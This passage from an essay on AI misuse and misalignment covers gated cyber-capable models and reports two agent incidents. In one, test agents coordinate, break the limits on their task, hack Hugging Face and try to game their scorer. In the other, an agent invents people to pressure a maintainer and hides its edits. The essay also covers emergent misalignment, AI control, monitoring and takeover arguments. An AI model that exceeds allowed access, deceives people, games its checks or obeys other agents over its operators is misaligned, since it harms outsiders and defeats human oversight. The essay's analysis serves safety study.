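Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain in the long run, because developers will be able to remove flaws before they ship new code. They point to an earlier kind of automated testing that did help attackers, as people had feared, but is now a standard defensive tool. They accept that attackers may gain first. A joint report by three security organisations, which CyberScoop quoted in June, warned that companies were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term. As forecast, patching teams have far more work, but so far the expected wave of attacks has not appeared in the figures.

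### The defenders without access

Jaya Baloo, the chief operating officer and head of security at Aisle, argues that restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers. Aisle sells AI tools for finding and fixing flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the question. In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, she says that a large company denied the best model can hire more people, but a small firm or a town council usually cannot. AI could do the most to make up for missing skills in these smaller organisations. Much of the software everyone depends on also comes from very small teams.

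Baloo compares the restrictions with the old export rules on encryption, which she says mainly delayed defenders, and with the first Wassenaar rule. The Wassenaar comparison is better because that rule also obstructed people who repair flaws. Unlike the weakening of encryption, the restriction on Mythos Preview did not make anyone's software less secure, and people without access still benefited when Microsoft or Mozilla fixed a flaw.

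She also states the case for restriction fairly. Intelligence agencies already have skilled hackers, but a model like Mythos Preview lets many more people attempt sophisticated attacks. Limits on access will not stop the most determined attackers, but they can make attacks harder and slow the spread of the ability. The experience of the engineers who woke up to a finished exploit is good evidence for this argument, and so is the number of flaws that were unpatched in April. If Anthropic had released the model that month without effective safeguards, attackers could have searched for the same flaws while almost none had a patch.

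The argument for restriction was therefore strong at first, but it depends on how defenders use the extra time, and it weakens as other models catch up, because small firms then face better-equipped attackers while still waiting for approval. The October scheme answers part of Baloo's objection by letting small security firms and individual researchers apply for the first level, and Anthropic aims to reply within days. But independent researchers who test clients' defences for a living cannot get Red Team Access, whatever their record.

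More access alone would not fix more flaws, because people already find far more than they can repair. Anthropic originally committed $100 million for use of the model and $4 million to open-source groups. In August it added a $35 million fund to help open-source developers fix flaws and to improve the security of critical infrastructure, but ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) notes that this too consists of credits for using Claude. Credits can pay for drafting a patch, but not for the time a volunteer spends checking it. On 8 October Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that the project had not yet reduced the risk of cyberattacks enough, and began offering open-source projects free, regular scans, which will give maintainers more reports to read.

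## AI agents that caused harm nobody asked for

Developers vet the users of models such as Mythos Preview because they expect misuse to start with a person who has a harmful aim. AI agents are systems that pursue a task over many steps with little human direction. In July 2026, hundreds of them broke into the servers of a company that nobody had told them to attack. The people who ran the agents wanted only a test result. The incident challenges the neutrality argument's assumption that a human user supplies the aim.

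### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, using a set of tests called ExploitGym. Each test gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a hidden string of text called a flag. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents were told to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other method would fail.

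Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and had access to about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. METR took no payment for the work, though OpenAI could remove confidential details from the published version.

Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access. Many had a task that they could not solve by permitted means. On 8 July one of these agents left a request for help in an internal system that other agents could reach. Others found it and answered, and about 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some also got onto the internet. By the afternoon of 11 July, most of the agents then using this message board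 were attacking Hugging Face, and about 700 took part in all. They ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

Many of the agents stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended them, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced the break-in without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's security staff did not notice unusual activity until 19 July. By then, agents had also gained full control of a research cluster inside OpenAI.

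About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use, although OpenAI had turned off its filters for hacking requests.

### What the agents were looking for

OpenAI reports that most of the agents had already worked out the correct flag by a shortcut before they broke in, so they had no need to steal the answers. Some had read the paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring software would also check whether they had used the permitted flaw, so they searched for information about the scorer in the hope of fooling it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the break-in did not improve their scores, and they could have passed by submitting the flags they had.

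Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had itself taken part in the attack, sort the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It tagged 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' records, 66 in credentials or shared infrastructure more generally, and 21 in helping other agents. It classed understanding the scorer as the main motive for about 60 and finding solutions or records as the main motive for about 30. This ranking is tentative because the investigators had little time to check the sorting and noticed that the model often accepted an agent's point of view uncritically. However, the agents also discussed the scorer at length in their messages to one another.

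An article in Fortune (2026), published before the transcripts had been analysed in public, claimed that the AI did not know it was hacking. It quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The employee may well be right, but many transcripts contradict the first claim. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task. One noted this and went on: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." (Words such as "know" and "want" are shorthand here for what the transcripts contain and what the agents did next. Whether a model has wants in any fuller sense makes no difference to the company whose servers it enters.)

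Ethical reservations changed the outcome in only a few cases. Of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing, more than 90 per cent joined in. A few refused, and one vetoed another's plan to email the owner of a private dataset. Wijk and colleagues found three to six agents whose reasoning mentioned alerting a human, but found none that alerted one.

Agents also took on goals from one another. OpenAI describes one agent that stopped because its task did not cover harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first continued as though someone with authority had approved. Others gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that might help the group. A person had set each agent's original task, but by this stage other agents were giving many of the orders.

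### Fake identities in a government test

Later that month the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem on a smaller scale. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which agents had to attack a simulated network. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models, and in 10 runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 such actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, in a single run.

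The behaviour appeared in about one in five of AISI's 43 runs with Mythos 5 and in one of its 35 runs with Sol. These rates are a poor guide to other settings because the actions were connected. Most were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and used instructions that an earlier agent had left in public.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the change, and when someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases only an alert human prevented it.

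Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI is still unsure when the agent believed its targets were real and when it believed they were part of the exercise. If it mistook the maintainer for a fictional character, its behavior was closer to a factual error than to disregard for people. That would matter for predicting what the model does elsewhere, but the mistake would not have made the project's users any safer.

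### Intelligence and goals

Nick Bostrom's 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will* gives the standard account of why a capable system might pursue something nobody wants. Its orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. That skill helps a system reach its goal but does not determine the goal, so a highly intelligent system could in principle have counting grains of sand as its final goal. The thesis says "almost" because a very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal.

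Some philosophers object that a sufficiently intelligent being would recognise moral truths and be moved by them. The thesis largely avoids this objection by defining intelligence narrowly, so that a system could plan very well and still lack whatever else it takes for moral truths to influence its behaviour. The thesis concerns only what is possible, not which goals developers will actually produce.

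The thesis gives the neutrality argument some support, because it implies that capability alone favours no particular end. But while people bring their own aims to a hammer or a spreadsheet, an agent's training gives it tendencies before anyone uses it. The drug-discovery program had a simple version of such a tendency, since its predictors favoured neither medicines nor poisons but its score favoured one over the other. This exception to neutrality was foreseeable, and Hähnel's account of misuse had already allowed for it.

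A related idea, instrumental convergence, explains why systems with very different goals might cause similar trouble. Power and resources help with nearly any goal, so a capable planner has a reason to acquire them. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) traces the idea mainly to Bostrom and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. The 66 agents whose reasoning showed a general interest in credentials or infrastructure fit this description, but they are weak evidence for the idea because nearly all of them had the same sort of goal.

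In both incidents, the agents tried to pass their tests, which is roughly what people had asked for, but disregarded the limits on how they could do it. This explains their behavior without assuming a strange final goal. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training had then reinforced it. The tendency to pursue the task by forbidden means therefore came from a flawed training process.

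### Insecure code and unrelated conversations

Training can change a model's behaviour in ways that are much harder to foresee. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and co-authors took GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already trained to be helpful and harmless, and trained it further on a narrow task. They used 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. None of the examples discussed ethics, violence or the future of humanity.

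The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some answers praised the enslavement of humans by AI or gave dangerous advice. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports such answers roughly 20 per cent of the time for GPT-4o and about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1. Betley and co-authors called the effect emergent misalignment. Misalignment is a system's failure to pursue the aims that its developers or users intend.

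In one comparison, researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a security class. The broad change in behaviour disappeared, so the code alone was not enough to cause it. The change seems to have depended on the first set of examples showing an assistant quietly harming the person it was helping.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) extended the experiment beyond code in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 questions in each. Every set of bad advice produced broad misalignment, but the matching sets of good advice did not. When asked how to make money quickly, a model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Subtle errors in the advice caused slightly more misalignment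 than obvious ones.

Wang and colleagues also tested a model that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks, which is closer to the Hugging Face case. It became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, though not broadly malicious. This is some reason to think that rewarding cheating in training can affect more than test scores, but it does not show that this happened to OpenAI's research model.

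The researchers broke the model's internal activity down into about 2.1 million patterns and looked for those that had become stronger after the bad training. One of them, which they called the "toxic persona", was usually active in text about morally questionable characters. Like the score in the drug-discovery program, this pattern could be used to steer toward harm or away from it. When the researchers strengthened it in the original GPT-4o, the model became misaligned, and when they weakened it in the misaligned models, much of the bad behaviour went away.

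The effect has held up in later work, although it varies. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that training on insecure code reduced alignment in all four models tested, two from OpenAI and two from Alibaba. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the damage as broad but uneven, since some questions produce far more bad answers than others. The reported rates depend heavily on which questions researchers ask and how strictly they judge the answers. The rates also come from models deliberately trained on bad examples, so they don't measure how ordinary users' models behave.

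Repairing a misaligned model can take surprisingly little training. Wang and colleagues removed the misalignment they could measure by training on 200 good examples, a thirtieth of the number that had caused it. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common remedies may hide the problem instead of removing it. In its experiments, a model could appear well behaved on ordinary questions and become misaligned again when a question came with material that resembled the original programming task, so a developer who tested only ordinary conversations would miss the problem.

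Emergent misalignment complicates the orthogonality thesis but does not contradict it. Almost any combination of ability and goal may be possible, but developers' current methods tend to change several tendencies at once. A developer who wants to adjust one behaviour therefore also has to test others that seem unrelated. This problem differs from the one described by the inseparability claim, because the model's capability may barely change while its inclination to use that capability shifts.

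### A normal technology, badly supervised

Many people would still call these systems tools. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can and should remain in control of AI, as they have with electricity and the internet, and that this does not require a breakthrough in alignment. They distinguish what a system is capable of from the power people give it. An organisation can limit a system's permissions, monitor what it does and add mechanisms that stop it when something goes wrong. Engineers already do this with other software they cannot fully trust.

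They also consider catastrophic misalignment speculative. They expect that an AI that interpreted its instructions in wildly harmful ways would fail in minor jobs first, and that few organisations would then trust it with important ones. On this view, responsibility stays with the people who build and deploy the system.

The incidents strongly support this argument. OpenAI ran the tests without the safeguards it uses for customers. When it later added its usual instructions and software, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in one evaluation. OpenAI also estimates that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too favorable, since the company had improved its monitors with hindsight, but even a weaker monitor might have helped, and none was running on these tests.

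The tests were poorly suited to persistent agents. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs. In late May, a team had seen an agent using a message board and reaching the internet, but the managers who dealt with a related outage in July never learned its significance.

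AISI also blames some of its own decisions. It gave the agents open internet access, had no monitoring designed for the test, and in some runs worded the task so that it seemed to have no permitted solution. It did not specifically tell the agents to leave real people alone, because it did not think models with alignment training needed that instruction.

But bad preparation does not explain every case. OpenAI's agents had clear instructions about which method to use, and their reasoning shows that they often recognised the limit they were crossing. Some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. This behaviour differs from a simple malfunction because it included looking for ways around people who might correct it.

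In both incidents, the dangerous behaviour reached outsiders during testing. This is also awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect testing and minor jobs to expose such behaviour before it can do serious damage. Their broader argument can accommodate the incidents if organisations treat testing a capable agent as hazardous in itself, and limit the agent's access as strictly as they would in a hospital or power station. OpenAI and AISI have both begun to tighten their tests in this way.

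The argument also conflates who is responsible with who chose the aim. The owner of a dog that bites a stranger may be entirely to blame without having chosen the victim. OpenAI can likewise be responsible for an attack that no employee wanted. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said that he saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, The Record reported. Ordinary negligence law fits the facts better than court decisions about tools that customers misuse, because OpenAI was running the agents itself and no malicious customer was involved.

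The incidents are fairly consistent with the claim that AI agents are tools for which people remain responsible, but they contradict the claim that a tool only ever carries out its user's aim. The neutrality argument relies on this second claim to locate all the danger in the user. A background check on OpenAI's researchers would not have prevented the attack.

### When the system obeys

One response is to build AI that reliably follows its users' intentions, but such a system will also obey users who want something terrible. The philosophers Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examine this problem for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a hypothetical system that surpasses humans in virtually every kind of thinking. A misaligned AGI may take control from humanity, since control would help it reach whatever goal it has, while an aligned AGI could be used by whoever directs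 it to dominate everyone else.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung take two objections to the first danger seriously. One, from the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin, is that extreme power may not help a system much more than moderate power would, and that trying to get it has downsides. They reply that the downsides would be small for a system far more capable than its opponents. They add that more resources would always help a system achieve a goal with no limit in time or space, such as maximising pleasure, which isn't true of a goal such as having fun tonight.

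The other objection is that a trained system may not pursue any single goal consistently. It may instead have habits triggered by particular circumstances, as people often do. The authors answer that a system able to do all intellectual work would have to be able to plan, and that even habits can include seeking power if training has rewarded it. They admit that this part of their argument is speculative. The Hugging Face agents behaved inconsistently, were often muddled, and interfered in each other's work, but they still gathered a great deal of access.

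On the second danger, Simon Friederich, another philosopher, argued in 2023 that a completely aligned AGI tries by definition to do whatever its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think this is too quick, because the danger depends on whose goals the system follows. If it follows the goals of a small group, everyone else is at risk. If it gives weight to the interests of everyone whose interests matter morally, nobody is left outside the group for it to be turned against. Alignment also comes in degrees, so a system might be aligned enough not to seize power but not enough to carry out a dictator's long and complicated plan.

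They argue that, in practice, almost anyone can use the methods that make models obedient. For example, the ratings that developers use to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests could equally be used to reward skilful lying. In a 2022 paper on one such method, constitutional AI, researchers at Anthropic acknowledged that the method could make it easier to train "pernicious systems". Another method directly changes the patterns inside a model, as Wang and colleagues did with the toxic persona.

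Any user can try to get around a model's refusals with prompts. Retraining the model requires either its weights or a service that lets customers adjust it, and changing its internal patterns requires the weights. Developers can do all three, so Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung worry about them as much as about users, including developers acting under pressure from a government.

Companies train models to refuse harmful requests as well as to obey, and a model that refuses well is both aligned and hard to misuse. Refusals do work against misuse, but users keep finding ways around them, and a small amount of further training can remove them. A helpful and honest model that has lost its refusals is more useful to a criminal than one that was never helpful.

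The objection still has some force. Much of the risk that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung attribute to alignment comes with any improvement that makes a tool more dependable. Better steering, for example, makes a car more useful for fleeing a crime, but it would be odd to count that against the steering without asking how many crashes it prevents. They would probably agree, since they say that alignment may be worth pursuing even if it always increases the risk of misuse. But nobody has measured how much alignment increases misuse or how much harm it prevents, and nobody can yet do so for AGI.

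A partly aligned model can be obedient enough to misuse but unreliable enough to cause accidents, and present systems have both problems. Claude followed instructions well enough to do most of the work in the 2025 espionage campaign, although it sometimes invented passwords. Mythos 5 was working on a task set by AISI when it tried to deceive strangers whom nobody had asked it to contact.

### Reducing one danger without increasing the other

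Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung look for measures that do not simply exchange one risk for the other. They consider robustness research promising, which aims to keep a model's behaviour stable in unfamiliar situations, including when someone is trying to manipulate it. A model that keeps to its limits under pressure is harder for a criminal to redirect and should also be less likely to abandon those limits when a task seems impossible. But a robust model with bad goals would be harder to correct.

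The same conflict arises over whether an AI should let people change its goals. Safety researchers often want this property, which they call corrigibility, so that developers can fix a system that turns out badly. But a system that accepts corrections from its owner will also accept them from a thief or dictator who has taken the owner's place. A system with a firm goal of resisting misuse might refuse them, but then its legitimate developers could not stop it either. One suggestion is to study whether some resistance to change could prevent misuse without making an AI takeover much more likely, though its proponents do not claim to know how to strike that balance.

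They are also interested in AI control, a set of methods that assume a model may be working against its operators and try to limit the damage it can do. A monitor can block an attack on an outside company whether the idea came from the agent or from a malicious user. AI control seems the most useful of the proposals for current systems, because a competent monitor could have recognised actions in both July incidents without determining what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI now requires that the reasoning of its more capable models be monitored whenever they use tools in training or evaluation. It expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false.

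Some of OpenAI's other changes are better at preventing accidents than misuse. The company is training agents to stop and report when a task is impossible, and to distrust instructions from anyone without authority. An agent with that training might have ignored the "GO" message. It would also more reliably obey whoever does have authority, which is the problem Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe.

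They therefore put much of their hope in governance. Independent assessments before release, clear liability, checks on the customers of computing providers, and less pressure on developers to race one another could reduce both risks. They would like papers on alignment methods to say how someone might misuse those methods, and safety tests to cover misuse by the developer as well as by its customers. Even a very good monitor can't protect against misuse by the company that owns it, so those tests would have to involve someone outside the company with the power to object.
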